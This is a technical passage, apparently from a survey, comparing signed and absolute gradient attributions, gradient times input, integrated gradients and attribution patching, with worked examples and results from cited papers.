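If one pixel has a frequency of 1 and another has a frequency of 2, their attributions at σ = 0.05 are 0.82 and 1.82, so the second ranks higher. At σ = 0.1 they are 0.45 and 0.17, so the first ranks higher. The factor ω² increases the attribution of higher-frequency pixels, while the exponential factor, which comes from the noise, reduces it.

In tests on ImageNet, squaring reduced the deletion score from 0.179 to 0.157 for SmoothGrad. For integrated gradients, it reduced the score from 0.182 to 0.168 without multiplication by the input, and from 0.204 to 0.187 with that multiplication. Lower scores are better, and all three improvements were statistically significant.

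For signed methods, the paper ranks features by their negated gradients, citing a minus sign in its frequency formula for the average gradient. That minus sign comes from multiplying two imaginary numbers, and the whole formula still equals the ordinary average gradient, so it gives no reason to reverse a ranking. If the negation put these features in the wrong order, some of the advantage of squaring in this comparison would come from that mistake.

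### Signs and known changes

Signs are most useful when the direction of the change is known in advance. *A matter of attitude* (Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda, 2023) separates the gradient of the predicted class's score into two maps. The positive map contains the pixels that would raise the score if brightened, and the negative map contains those that would raise it if darkened. The paper ranks the pixels within each map by gradient size, so those with large negative gradients no longer come last.

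They tested the maps on six combinations of network and dataset by overwriting the highest-ranked pixels and checking how many images kept their original predicted class. They measured the area under the resulting curve, which is smaller when predictions change sooner. The signed map had a smaller area than the absolute gradient in every case. With black as the replacement, the areas ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the positive map and from 0.23 to 0.49 for the absolute gradient. With white, they ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the negative map and from 0.21 to 0.46 for the absolute gradient.

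This is expected if a gradient's sign indicates a direction. Replacing the pixels in the positive map with black darkens them, which is the harmful direction according to their gradients. The absolute ranking mixes these pixels with others that help the prediction when darkened. But positive gradients are not more important than negative ones in general, since the negative map does about as well when the replacement is white.

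Llorente and colleagues also argue that the signs and sizes of the other classes' gradients carry information. They call a pixel "active" if brightening it raises the predicted class's score more than any other class's score, and "inactive" if darkening it has that effect. In the earlier three-class example, feature B has score gradients of (0.9, −1, 0) and is active. Feature A, with (1, 3, 0), has a positive gradient for the true class but is not active, because increasing it raises the second class's score more.

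The loss gradient compares a pixel's effect on the chosen class's score with its effect on each other class's score. For an active pixel, none of these comparisons favors another class, so increasing the pixel cannot raise the loss to first order, whatever the class probabilities are. For other pixels, the sign of the loss gradient can depend on those probabilities.

In the deletion tests, though, the comparison with other classes added little. The active map never did better than the positive map, and the inactive map did better than the negative map in only one of six cases. The test may be somewhat unfair to the active and inactive maps, because about half their pixels have a score of zero. Once the experimenters had overwritten the rest, they had nothing left to delete, so the curve stopped falling.

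### Restoring the sign along a path

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested the effect of the sign in a more controlled way. Their method, ERIG, moves from a black image to the actual image in 200 steps. At each step it divides the change in the output among the features, weighted by a softmax of their squared gradients. These weights are never negative, but a feature's final attribution can be, because the output may fall during some steps. For comparison, they built an otherwise identical variant that multiplies each weight by the sign of the feature's gradient at that step.

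They compared the two versions on six image classifiers. The table gives the range across the six networks.

| Measure | Without the gradient's sign | With the gradient's sign |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | 0.11–0.16 | 0.18–0.25 |
| Pixels correctly marked as object or background | 0.60–0.71 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.33–0.56 | 0.70–0.80 |
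| Noise score (higher means less noise) | 16.8–20.7 | 11.0–12.6 |

Restoring the sign improved the overlap with the object in every network, but it also made the deletion scores worse and the maps noisier. The noise score is minus the base-10 logarithm of the estimated noise variance, so the differences of 5.8 to 8.7 points mean that the signed maps had an estimated variance at least 600,000 times as large. The signed maps were also less stable, by a factor of two to about two hundred on the researchers' main measure, when the researchers slightly altered the image.

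Myana and colleagues explain the trade-off by the cancellation of positive and negative gradients. The unsigned version accumulates a feature's influence whether its gradient is positive or negative. The signed version gives a feature a large attribution only if its gradient has a fairly consistent sign along the path. They suggest that this consistency is more typical of pixels on the object, while the effects of background pixels tend to cancel. The network may still respond to a pixel whose contributions have cancelled, which would account for the signed version's worse deletion scores.

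The improvement in localisation is less clear than the overlap suggests. The share of correctly marked pixels fell in all six networks, so the signed maps must have marked much more background as object. The scoring method may have contributed. The researchers rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and, for each of a series of thresholds, marked the pixels above it as object. If a map has large values of both signs, this rescaling can put attributions of zero near the middle of the range, so the lower thresholds would mark most of the image as object. That would raise the average overlap and lower the accuracy even if the map located the object poorly.

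The size of the noise gap may also be partly specific to ERIG, because its softmax keeps the weights nearly equal over much of the path. Multiplying these weights by +1 or −1 turns an almost flat map into one that jumps between neighbouring pixels, and a tiny change in a gradient close to zero can flip the sign. An ordinary signed gradient passes through zero smoothly.

Myana and colleagues keep the sign of the final attribution, which shows whether a feature gained its weight mainly while the class score was rising or falling. They object only to the sign of the gradient at each step, because it can change from one point on the path to the next. They recommend the unsigned version by default and the signed one for locating objects, though the fall in pixel accuracy weakens the second recommendation.

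## Gradient times input as an estimate of removal

Removing a feature usually changes its value by a large amount, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a very small change. Gradient times input estimates the effect of removal by assuming that the gradient stays constant as the feature goes from its current value to zero. The estimate fails when the gradient changes along the way, and it can mislead when zero does not represent the feature's absence well.

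### The first-order estimate

Suppose an experimenter replaces feature i, whose value is x_i, with a baseline b_i and leaves the other features alone. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line through its current value, gives

L(after) − L(before) ≈ g_i · (b_i − x_i)

where g_i is the derivative dL/dx_i at the original input. With a baseline of zero, the right-hand side becomes −g_i x_i. Gradient times input is therefore the estimated change in the loss with its sign reversed. A negative product means that removing the feature should raise the loss, so the feature supports the label. The strongest supporters have the most negative products.

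For a class score, the signs have the opposite meaning. Removing the feature lowers the score by about x_i · dS_c/dx_i, so the features that most strongly support the class have the most positive products. Akita and colleagues use this version with x_i − b_i in place of x_i, and describe it as the negative of the first-order Taylor term. Sorting loss-based products from highest to lowest, as for a score, puts the features that most strongly oppose the class at the top.

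Captum's "Input X Gradient" multiplies the input by the gradient and keeps the sign. The baseline is always zero because the code has no setting for it. To use another baseline b_i, a user has to compute the gradient separately and multiply it by x_i − b_i.

### Removing features from the four-feature model

The four-feature model is small enough to compare the estimates with the real effects. Its loss for label 1 is 0.127 before any removal. The table shows the effect of setting each feature to zero, one at a time.

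| Feature | Gradient times input | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss | Loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.238 | +0.238 | +0.566 | 0.693 |
| 2 | +0.358 | −0.358 | −0.120 | 0.007 |
| 3 | −0.298 | +0.298 | +0.847 | 0.974 |
| 4 | −0.179 | +0.179 | +0.347 | 0.474 |

Sorting the products from most negative to most positive gives 3, 1, 4, 2, which is also the order of the actual losses. The product correctly marks feature 4 as a supporter, even though feature 4, like feature 2, has a positive loss gradient.

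The sizes are much less accurate. For the three supporters, the estimates are about a third to a half of the actual changes, while the estimate for feature 2 is three times too large. It implies that removing feature 2 would lower the loss from 0.127 to −0.231, which is impossible because cross-entropy cannot be negative. Sorting the features by the absolute value of their estimates gives 2, 3, 1, 4, so the feature whose removal actually changes the loss least comes first.

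These errors arise because the loss curve gets steeper as the score falls and flattens as the score rises. A tangent line to such a curve lies below it everywhere except where they touch, so the estimate understates increases in the loss and overstates decreases. The signed order is still right because a higher score always means a lower loss. Feature 3 adds the most to the score, so removing it leaves the lowest score and the highest loss. The same argument applies to any model with one output and a linear score.

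### Linear scores and integrated gradients

For the score, the products also have the right sizes. They are (2, −3, 2.5, 1.5), and removing any one feature lowers the score by exactly its product. They add up to 3, the difference between the model's score of 2 and its score of −1 when all four features are zero. The method is exact for any linear score because the gradient is constant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that practitioners regularly inspect the products of coefficients and feature values to debug linear models, and by analogy treats gradient times input as a reasonable starting point for deep networks.

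When the gradient does change, integrated gradients averages it along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x. For a function F, the attribution of feature i is

(x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the features move together from their baselines to their actual values. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness.

A program approximates the integral with a finite number of points. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) averages the gradients at b + (k/m)(x − b) for k = 1, 2, …, m, with m set to 200. If m is 1, the only point is x itself, and if the baseline b is zero as well, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

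Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of removing a single feature also has this form. It equals x_i times the average derivative as feature i alone moves from zero to its present value. For a zero baseline, the three quantities differ only in where they take the derivative:

- gradient times input: at the actual input
- removal of one feature: along a path on which only that feature changes
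- integrated gradients: along a path on which all the features change together

In the four-feature model, integrated gradients for the loss are (−0.791, +1.186, −0.989, −0.593). Their sum, −1.186, is exactly the loss on the actual input minus the loss with all four features at zero. But feature 2 still has the largest absolute value, even though removing it alone has the smallest effect. Averaging gradients along the line gives the correct total for removing all four features at once, but it doesn't ensure that each value is correct for removing that feature alone.

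In some nonlinear networks, the averaging makes no difference. If a network uses only ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and has no bias terms, doubling the input doubles every class score. The gradient is then the same at every point between zero and the input, so the two methods give identical attributions for the score.

### Saturation and second derivatives

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, gradient times input is 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient over points between 0 and the input, then multiplies by the input. With five evenly spaced points, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average is 0.4, because the first two gradients are 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying by the input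 gives 0.8, and the result approaches the correct value of 1 as more points are used. According to the paper, integrated gradients usually takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, object to gradient times input for language models on the same grounds, and propose using second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. For the removal of one feature, the Taylor estimate with a second-order term is

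−g_i x_i + ½ h_i x_i²

where h_i is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that feature. In the four-feature model, this gives changes of +0.448, +0.115, +0.626 and +0.297. The estimates for the three supporters are closer to the actual changes than before. But the estimate for feature 2 now has the wrong sign, since removing it lowers the loss by 0.120. The formula assumes that the curve keeps bending as sharply as it does at the input, whereas the loss flattens out as the score rises.

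On a flat part of the function, the second derivative at the input is also zero, so it doesn't help either. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate vanishing gradients with log(1 + exp(z)) for very negative z, but the first and second derivatives there are both about exp(z), so the second is as tiny as the first. As well as using curvature, their full method masks each token and measures how much the predicted distribution changes. Its scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction.

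### Interactions between features

A feature's effect can also depend on the values of other features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* considers the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3). The output is 1, and a small change in x₂ does not affect it, so gradient times input gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Yet setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients also gives 1 and 0, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the line from zero. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the features could move from the baseline to their actual values, gives each feature one half. The paper calls the choice between these results somewhat subjective. Neither result matches the effects of removing one feature at a time, which are 1 and 1. Those effects cannot be shares of the output, because they add up to 2 and the output is 1.

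Ancona and colleagues generalize this difficulty. They say a method satisfies "Sensitivity-n" if, for every set of n features, the attributions add up to the change in output when all n are set to zero together. They prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and the other methods they compare satisfy it for every n only when the model behaves linearly, in which case all the methods agree. A single number per feature cannot represent both separate effects and interactions.

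A method may still come close to the effect of removal in practice. For 1,000 inputs from each dataset, one test drew 100 random sets of features at each of several sizes and measured the correlation between the summed attributions and the change in output when the features were removed. For a shallow network that classifies film reviews, the correlation was close to its maximum at almost every size for every method, because the words contribute almost independently of one another. In a small MNIST network with tanh units, gradient times input came closer to the effects of removing single pixels than the other gradient-based methods did. Evaluating the gradient at a single point is therefore not always a disadvantage, particularly when estimating the effect of removing one feature.

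### Inputs equal to zero

A feature with a value of zero always gets a product of zero, whatever its gradient. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, placed a black square on 2,000 of 4,000 photographs at random and trained a network to detect the square. The network was 99.8% accurate, and only the square distinguished the two groups of photographs. They then applied Rectified Gradient, which discards weak signals during backpropagation and multiplies the result by the input, so every score inside the black square was zero.

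The multiplication alone guarantees this result, so plain gradient times input would also give zeros. Changing the pixel range from [0, 255] to [−0.5, 0.5] only moves the blind spot from black to middle grey. With an ImageNet classifier that used this range, Rectified Gradient suppressed the grey parts of great grey owls.

Brocki and Chung call this a bias and propose leaving out the multiplication. With black as the baseline, though, a black pixel's score of zero is correct, because overwriting it with black changes nothing. But black does not represent the absence of a black square, so replacing the square with the photograph behind it would be a better comparison. Leaving out the multiplication makes the square visible, but the map then shows sensitivity and no longer estimates the effect of removal.

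### Moving the zero point

Unlike the plain gradient, the product does not depend on the scale of a feature's units. Recording feature 3 in decimetres makes its gradient ten times larger but its value ten times smaller. Moving the zero point, however, does change the product. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is 293 kelvin, and a model that uses kelvin can make the same predictions with the same gradient, but the product will be almost 15 times as large.

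Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrate this on MNIST. They trained a network on pixels between 0 and 1, then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. A unit in the first layer computes wᵀx + b. If the input changes to x + m, changing the bias to b − wᵀm leaves the unit's output as it was:

wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

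Everything after the first layer is therefore identical. The two networks have the same weights, predictions and gradients, and both are 98.3% accurate. But gradient times input changes by g_i m_i for each pixel, so its heatmaps differ. The background gets no attribution in the first version, where black is zero, and the white strokes of the digit get none in the second, where white is zero.

Kindermans and colleagues regard the difference as a failure, since the model has not changed. But the two heatmaps can also be read as estimates of different things, since the first estimates the effect of turning each pixel black and the second estimates the effect of turning it white. This change in what is estimated is dangerous because it happens in the preprocessing, where a reader of the heatmap is unlikely to notice it.

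Tabular data has the same problem, because programs often subtract each column's mean. Suppose the average of feature 3 in the four-feature model is 5. After subtraction, its value is 0, and the bias rises from −1 to 1.5 to keep the prediction the same. But the loss product of feature 3 goes from −0.298 to zero, so the strongest supporting feature now ranks third, behind features 1 and 4. This result is reasonable if "removing" the feature means replacing it with its average, but wrong if it means setting the length to zero.

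Choosing the baseline in the original units and transforming it with the data solves this problem, because the difference x_i − b_i then stays the same when the zero point moves. In the MNIST experiment, integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, and different maps when it was a vector of zeros.

Kindermans and colleagues also found a way round the black baseline. To obtain any desired attribution a_i for a chosen image, they solved for the shift

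m_i = a_i / g_i − x_i

They used a hand-drawn cat as the desired attribution and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with either baseline. The shift varied from pixel to pixel, but the black baseline was uniform and did not change with it. Applying the same shift to the baseline would have defeated the attack, but that requires knowing about the shift.

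### Recovering the sign of a contribution

Brocki and Chung (2023) argue that the gradient alone cannot give the sign of a contribution. For the linear model f(x) = wx, the gradient is w whether x is positive or negative, but the feature's contribution is wx. Multiplying the gradient by the input therefore gives the correct sign, as it did for feature 4. This argument assumes a baseline of zero. For any other baseline b, x must be replaced with x − b.

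In deep networks, the sign of the product often changes rapidly from one pixel to the next. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods predicted the sign of an attribution poorly on the image classifier Inception V3, and they blamed this for the noise in the heatmaps. Brocki and Chung suspected that the test was part of the problem, because overwriting pixels produces images unlike any in the training data. The class score may fall for that reason even if the pixels counted against the class.

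To reduce this effect, they trained networks on images with missing pixels, setting random pixels and small squares to zero in half of the training batches. This lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on ImageNet and 2 on Food101, a dataset of food photographs. They then set pixels to zero in order of attribution, once from highest to lowest and once in reverse, and recorded the logit of the predicted class. They measured fidelity as the area between the two logit curves, which should be large for a good ranking and is zero on average for a random one.

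| Food101 network | Signed gradient times input | Absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.7 | 15.5 |
| Training with missing pixels | 66.0 | 24.8 |

After this training, the signed product also did better than the absolute gradient on the other two datasets, with 45.6 against 18.7 on ImageNet and 47.0 against 16.9 on CIFAR-10. The measure somewhat favours signed rankings, because removing pixels from the bottom of a correct signed ranking removes opposing pixels and raises the logit, while doing so with an absolute ranking can at best leave the logit unchanged. The test also overwrites pixels with zero, the baseline that gradient times input assumes.

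The shape of the curves is better evidence about the signs. In the networks trained with missing pixels, the logit rose while the researchers removed pixels with negative attributions, then fell. Removing pixels at random produced no such rise. In the ordinary networks, the logit fell from the start. Brocki and Chung also applied integrated gradients to a photograph of beef tartare. The strongest positive and negative attributions, about 2% of the pixels each, were mixed together and lay mostly on the food. The logit rose when they removed the negative ones first and fell when they removed the positive ones first.

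They conclude that rapid changes of sign within an object may be meaningful, because neighbouring pixels may give a network evidence both for and against a class. The results support this for groups of pixels but do not show that each pixel's sign is right. One way to test that would be to blur the attributions so that neighbouring pixels share a sign and see whether the ranking gets worse. The special training also changes the network, and possibly its gradients, so the signs may be less reliable in an ordinary network such as the one Ancona and colleagues tested.

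### Multiplying by only the sign of the input

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues use an intermediate formula, sgn(x_i) · g_i, where g_i is the gradient of the predicted class's logit and sgn(x_i) is the sign of the input (+1, −1 or 0). They call the result a "signed" input gradient, which is easy to confuse with the raw gradient. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this signed version did better than absolute gradients when they kept fewer than half of the pixels.

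The formula gives the rate at which the score changes as the feature moves away from zero. It has the same sign as the full product, so in a linear model it also separates features that raise the score from those that lower it. Brocki and Chung's argument for multiplying by the input therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But the formula leaves out how far the feature is from zero, so it does not estimate the effect of removing the feature.

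For the score in the four-feature model, the formula gives (2, −3, 0.5, 1), while the full product gives (2, −3, 2.5, 1.5). Feature 4 is a supporter in both. But the order of the supporters changes from 3, 1, 4 under the full product to 1, 4, 3 under the formula, because feature 3's large contribution comes from its value of 5, and its weight is only 0.5. Like the absolute gradient, the formula depends on the units.

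Gradient times the sign of the input also depends on the zero point, sometimes more abruptly than gradient times input does. If pixels run from 0 to 1, every pixel that is not black has a positive sign, so the formula gives the raw gradient with the black pixels set to zero. If a program first subtracts 0.5, the attribution of every pixel darker than middle grey changes sign. The attribution of a pixel just below middle grey is then its full gradient with the sign reversed, whereas its gradient times input would be close to zero.

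## One score per pixel, token or model component

A pixel in a colour photograph has three input values, for red, green and blue, and a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) with an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Backpropagation returns a derivative for each of these numbers. Ranking pixels or tokens requires combining each one's derivatives into a single score, and taking absolute values before adding rather than after can reverse the ranking.

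### Adding before or after the absolute value

Suppose each token's embedding has two numbers. Gradient times input gives +3 and −3 for token A, and 0.5 and 0.5 for token B. Adding the products gives 0 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks first. Adding their absolute values gives 6 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. Taking the absolute value after adding still ranks B first, because A's sum is zero.

The plain sum is the right choice for estimating the effect of removing a token, because removal takes away all the numbers in the embedding together. A's two effects therefore cancel, at least to first order. The absolute sum of 6 is instead the largest change the gradient predicts if each number could separately rise or fall by its own size.

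The absolute sum also depends on the axes of the embedding, which are largely arbitrary. If the next layer is linear, its weights can be adjusted to cancel a rotation of the embedding, so the model's outputs stay the same. Suppose A's embedding is (1, 1) and its gradient is (3, −3). Rotating both 45 degrees clockwise gives about (1.41, 0) and (0, −4.24). Both products are now zero, so the absolute sum falls from 6 to 0. The plain sum, which is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, is 0 in both cases.

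### Norms, maxima and dot products

Most papers use one of a few rules. Each corresponds to a different change in the input.

| Rule | Keeps a sign? | Predicted effect that it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute derivative | No | Changing only the most sensitive number by one unit |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute derivatives) | No | Changing every number by one unit, each in its more effective direction |
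| L2 norm (square root of the sum of squares) | No | Moving the whole vector a distance of one in the steepest direction |
| Plain sum of derivatives | Yes | Raising every number by one unit |
| Dot product of derivatives and values | Yes | Setting every number to zero (with the sign reversed) |

Rules that drop the sign can still rank pixels differently. If one pixel has derivatives of (4, 0, 0) and another has (2.5, 2.5, 2.5), the first ranks higher by the largest absolute derivative, 4 against 2.5. The second ranks higher by the L1 norm, 7.5 against 4, and by the L2 norm, 4.3 against 4. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute derivative for colour images, whereas Sundararajan, Taly and Yan summed the absolute derivatives in their study of GoogLeNet, so their maps are not strictly comparable even though both show absolute gradients.

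For a pixel, the plain sum measures how the output changes when red, green and blue rise equally, making the pixel brighter. If the derivatives are (5, −5, 0), the sum is zero, even though the output would change strongly if the pixel turned from green to red. Raising every number in an embedding equally has no such meaning. Rotating the embedding space also changes the plain sum, the L1 norm and the largest absolute derivative, but not the L2 norm or the dot product, so those two are more natural choices for tokens.

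Unlike the L2 norm, the dot product can separate supporting tokens from opposing ones, but its sign may be fragile. The dot product is the gradient's length times the embedding's length times the cosine of the angle between them. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the language model GPT-2 Small, typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.04. The dot product can therefore be a small sum of many larger terms that mostly cancel, and a modest error in the gradient can change its sign. The L2 norm avoids this problem but measures only sensitivity.

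### Signed and absolute scores for tokens

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar compared signed and absolute scores on 16 text-classification datasets. They used RoBERTa, a language model whose input tokens can be replaced with a special mask token, and trained it on partly masked texts so that it could handle masked inputs. They then masked the highest-ranked tokens in steps, recalculated the scores after each step, and compared the model's performance with its performance under random masking.

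Madsen and colleagues measure the area between the two performance curves as a percentage of the area for an ideal absolute ranking, which would destroy all the useful information in the first step. Random order scores 0. A signed ranking can exceed 100, because masking only the supporting tokens can push the model towards the wrong label. They accept that this may make the comparison with absolute rankings unfair.

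They differentiate the model's class output, so a positive gradient-times-input product marks a token that supports the class. The input for each token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the word that is present and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Multiplying the gradient by this vector leaves a single number, equal to the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding. The signed variant keeps this number, and the absolute variant drops its sign. The plain gradient has no signed variant in their tests because they take its L1 or L2 norm over the vocabulary.

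The table gives results for SST2, a collection of film-review sentences, and bAbI-2, a set of artificial reading-comprehension questions. Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and measures the effect directly. Beam search looks for the masking order that most degrades the model's prediction.

| Score | SST2, absolute | SST2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 40.4 | – | 96.3 | – |
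| Gradient times input | 23.5 | −12.2 | 92.0 | 65.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3 | 105.6 | 98.3 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.9 | 171.3 | 96.3 | 136.0 |
| Beam search | – | 187.3 | – | 139.2 |

With the smaller of the two RoBERTa models, keeping the sign made gradient times input worse on all 16 datasets, and the signed version's average result was worse than random order on eight of them. For integrated gradients, keeping the sign helped on every dataset except CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, where the signed scores got 27.5 and the absolute ones 29.8. Leave-one-out also did much better with its sign. Whether the sign helps or hurts evidently depends on how well the method estimates it.

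The gradient norm did better than the absolute dot product on 15 of the 16 datasets, all but bAbI-3, and the choice between the L1 and L2 norms hardly mattered. This favours the norm for ranking tokens by importance in this model. But the norm used here covers every word in the vocabulary, so it reflects sensitivity to replacing a token with other words, and the result may not hold exactly for the norm of the embedding gradient.

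Madsen and colleagues were surprised that gradient times input did so badly when the plain gradient and integrated gradients did much better. One possible reason is that RoBERTa first adds a position vector (and another vector that is the same for every token) to the word's embedding, then normalises the total. Multiplying the total by a constant therefore has almost no effect on the output, so the dot product of the total and the gradient is close to zero. This means the word's own product roughly cancels the product for the added vectors, which makes it a poor estimate of the word's importance. Integrated gradients largely avoids the problem because it scales the word's embedding up from zero while the added vectors stay fixed, which changes the direction of the total.

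Gradient times input assumes a baseline of zero, but the test replaces the token with a mask, and this mismatch may also contribute. Integrated gradients has the same mismatch, though, and its signs were still useful.

### Averaging over a dataset

Averaging a feature's attributions over many examples can cause cancellation again. If a feature scores +2 on half the examples and −2 on the other half, its signed mean is 0 and its mean absolute value is 2. A feature that always scores +0.5 ranks above it by signed mean and below it by mean absolute value.

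The absolute mean has the opposite weakness, because positive and negative noise no longer cancel. If a feature's attributions are Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their absolute mean is about 0.8. A noisy feature can therefore rank above one with a small but consistent effect.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, report the signed mean together with a measure of agreement. They studied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites GPT-2 Small's internal activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and explained the probes with SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution over the different orders in which the features could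 be added.

For the linear probe, they calculate each feature's mean signed SHAP value over 2,000 sentences and its sign consistency, the share of sentences in which the value has the majority sign. When the mean is near zero, a sign consistency of about one half means that positive and negative values have cancelled, and a sign consistency close to one means that the values are small. But sign consistency ignores the size of the values. A feature that scores −0.1 in nine sentences and +5 in the tenth has a mean of +0.41 even though 90% of its values are negative.

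The linear probe shows how complete the cancellation can be. In a linear model, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input all give the same attribution,

w_j · (x_j − b_j)

where w_j is the feature's weight, x_j is its value and b_j is its average over 100 background sentences. The signed mean is therefore w_j times the difference between the feature's average in the evaluated sentences and its average in the background. Both sets of sentences come from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly sampling error. With enough sentences in both sets, the signed mean would approach zero for every feature, however large its weight. The absolute mean would not, because it averages the distance from b_j.

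Their experiments fit this account. They increased the activation of one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". Across 116 features, the signed mean attribution had a rank correlation of −0.05 with the signed change, compared with 0.41 for the probe's signed weights.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also removed features from 100 individual sentences and compared the effects in each sentence with its own attributions and with the averages. For each sentence, the table covers only the active features. "Direction" compares signed scores with signed effects, and "size" compares their absolute values.

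| Probe | Comparison | Attribution for the sentence | Average attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Linear | Size | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Small neural network | Direction | 0.09 | −0.44 |
| Small neural network | Size | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The averages predicted the size of an effect better for the small neural network, while the difference for the linear probe was not statistically significant. But they predicted direction much worse, and their correlations with it were negative, possibly because every sentence shares the same errors in the background averages. The correlations for individual sentences were also weak, so avoiding the average does not make the signs reliable. These results come from one model, one layer and one task.

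The order of operations also matters when averaging whole gradient vectors. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the parts that move information between tokens, and includes two baselines based on gradients with respect to each head's weights. "Magnitude" averages the squared lengths of the gradients, so gradients from different examples can't cancel. "Direction" scales each gradient to a length of one, averages the vectors and takes the length of the result, which is close to zero when the gradients point in different directions.

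Neither Magnitude nor Direction was very useful for ranking heads. When the highest-ranked heads were patched, Magnitude stayed close to random order on the six tasks in the main comparison. On four of those tasks, Direction did no better than random, or worse, over most of the range. Consistent gradients are evidently not enough to identify the heads that matter, though Direction also ignores the size of each gradient.

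### Attribution patching

Researchers apply the same arithmetic inside language models when they look for a circuit, the set of components and connections that performs a particular task. They can test a component by activation patching, in which they run the model on an ordinary input, replace the component's activation with the one from a counterfactual input (usually a similar text with a different answer), and measure the change in a metric m. Exact patching needs a separate run for every component or connection, which takes too long in large models.

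Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give the formula for an edge, a connection from component u to component v:

score = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

Here a_u is the output of u on the ordinary input, a′_u is its output on the counterfactual input, and the gradient is taken with respect to the input of v. The formula is gradient times input with a′_u as the baseline. A positive score means that replacing a_u with a′_u should lower m.

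The activations are vectors, so the dot product adds many signed products. If the difference between the activations is (1, −2) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.4), the products are 0.5 and −0.8 and the score is −0.3. Replacing the activation should therefore raise m by about 0.3. Adding the absolute values of the products would give 1.3 and hide the direction of the change.

### The metric and the meaning of the sign

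The metric m determines whether a positive score is good or bad for the right answer. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.7. Patching component A raises this to 0.8, and patching component B lowers it to 0.6. A therefore opposes the right answer and B supports it. The table shows the exact change in three metrics.

| Metric | Patching A | Patching B |
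|---|---|---|
| Logit difference (right answer minus wrong answer) | +0.54 | −0.44 |
| Loss for the right answer | −0.13 | +0.15 |
| KL divergence from the original output | +0.028 | +0.022 |

The logit difference and the loss both separate A from B, but with opposite signs. As with gradient times input, the highest-scoring components are therefore supporting ones when the scores come from the logit difference and opposing ones when they come from the loss.

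The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so both changes are positive and A and B look alike.

### Signed and absolute rankings in MIB

MIB is a benchmark for methods that explain language models, and one part of it tests circuits. It keeps the edges in a circuit, replaces the activations on all the others with counterfactual ones, and calculates

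f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where m is a logit difference. An f of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. If the circuit leaves out edges that oppose the right answer, f can exceed 1.

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used this kind of measure for two purposes, so they split it into two scores. Both use circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuits perform the task. It is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely the circuits match the behavior of the full model, including the parts that work against the right answer. It is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

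They rank the edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, then keep the highest-ranked edges. The table shows the results for a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

| Method | GPT-2 Small, CPR | GPT-2 Small, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
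| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
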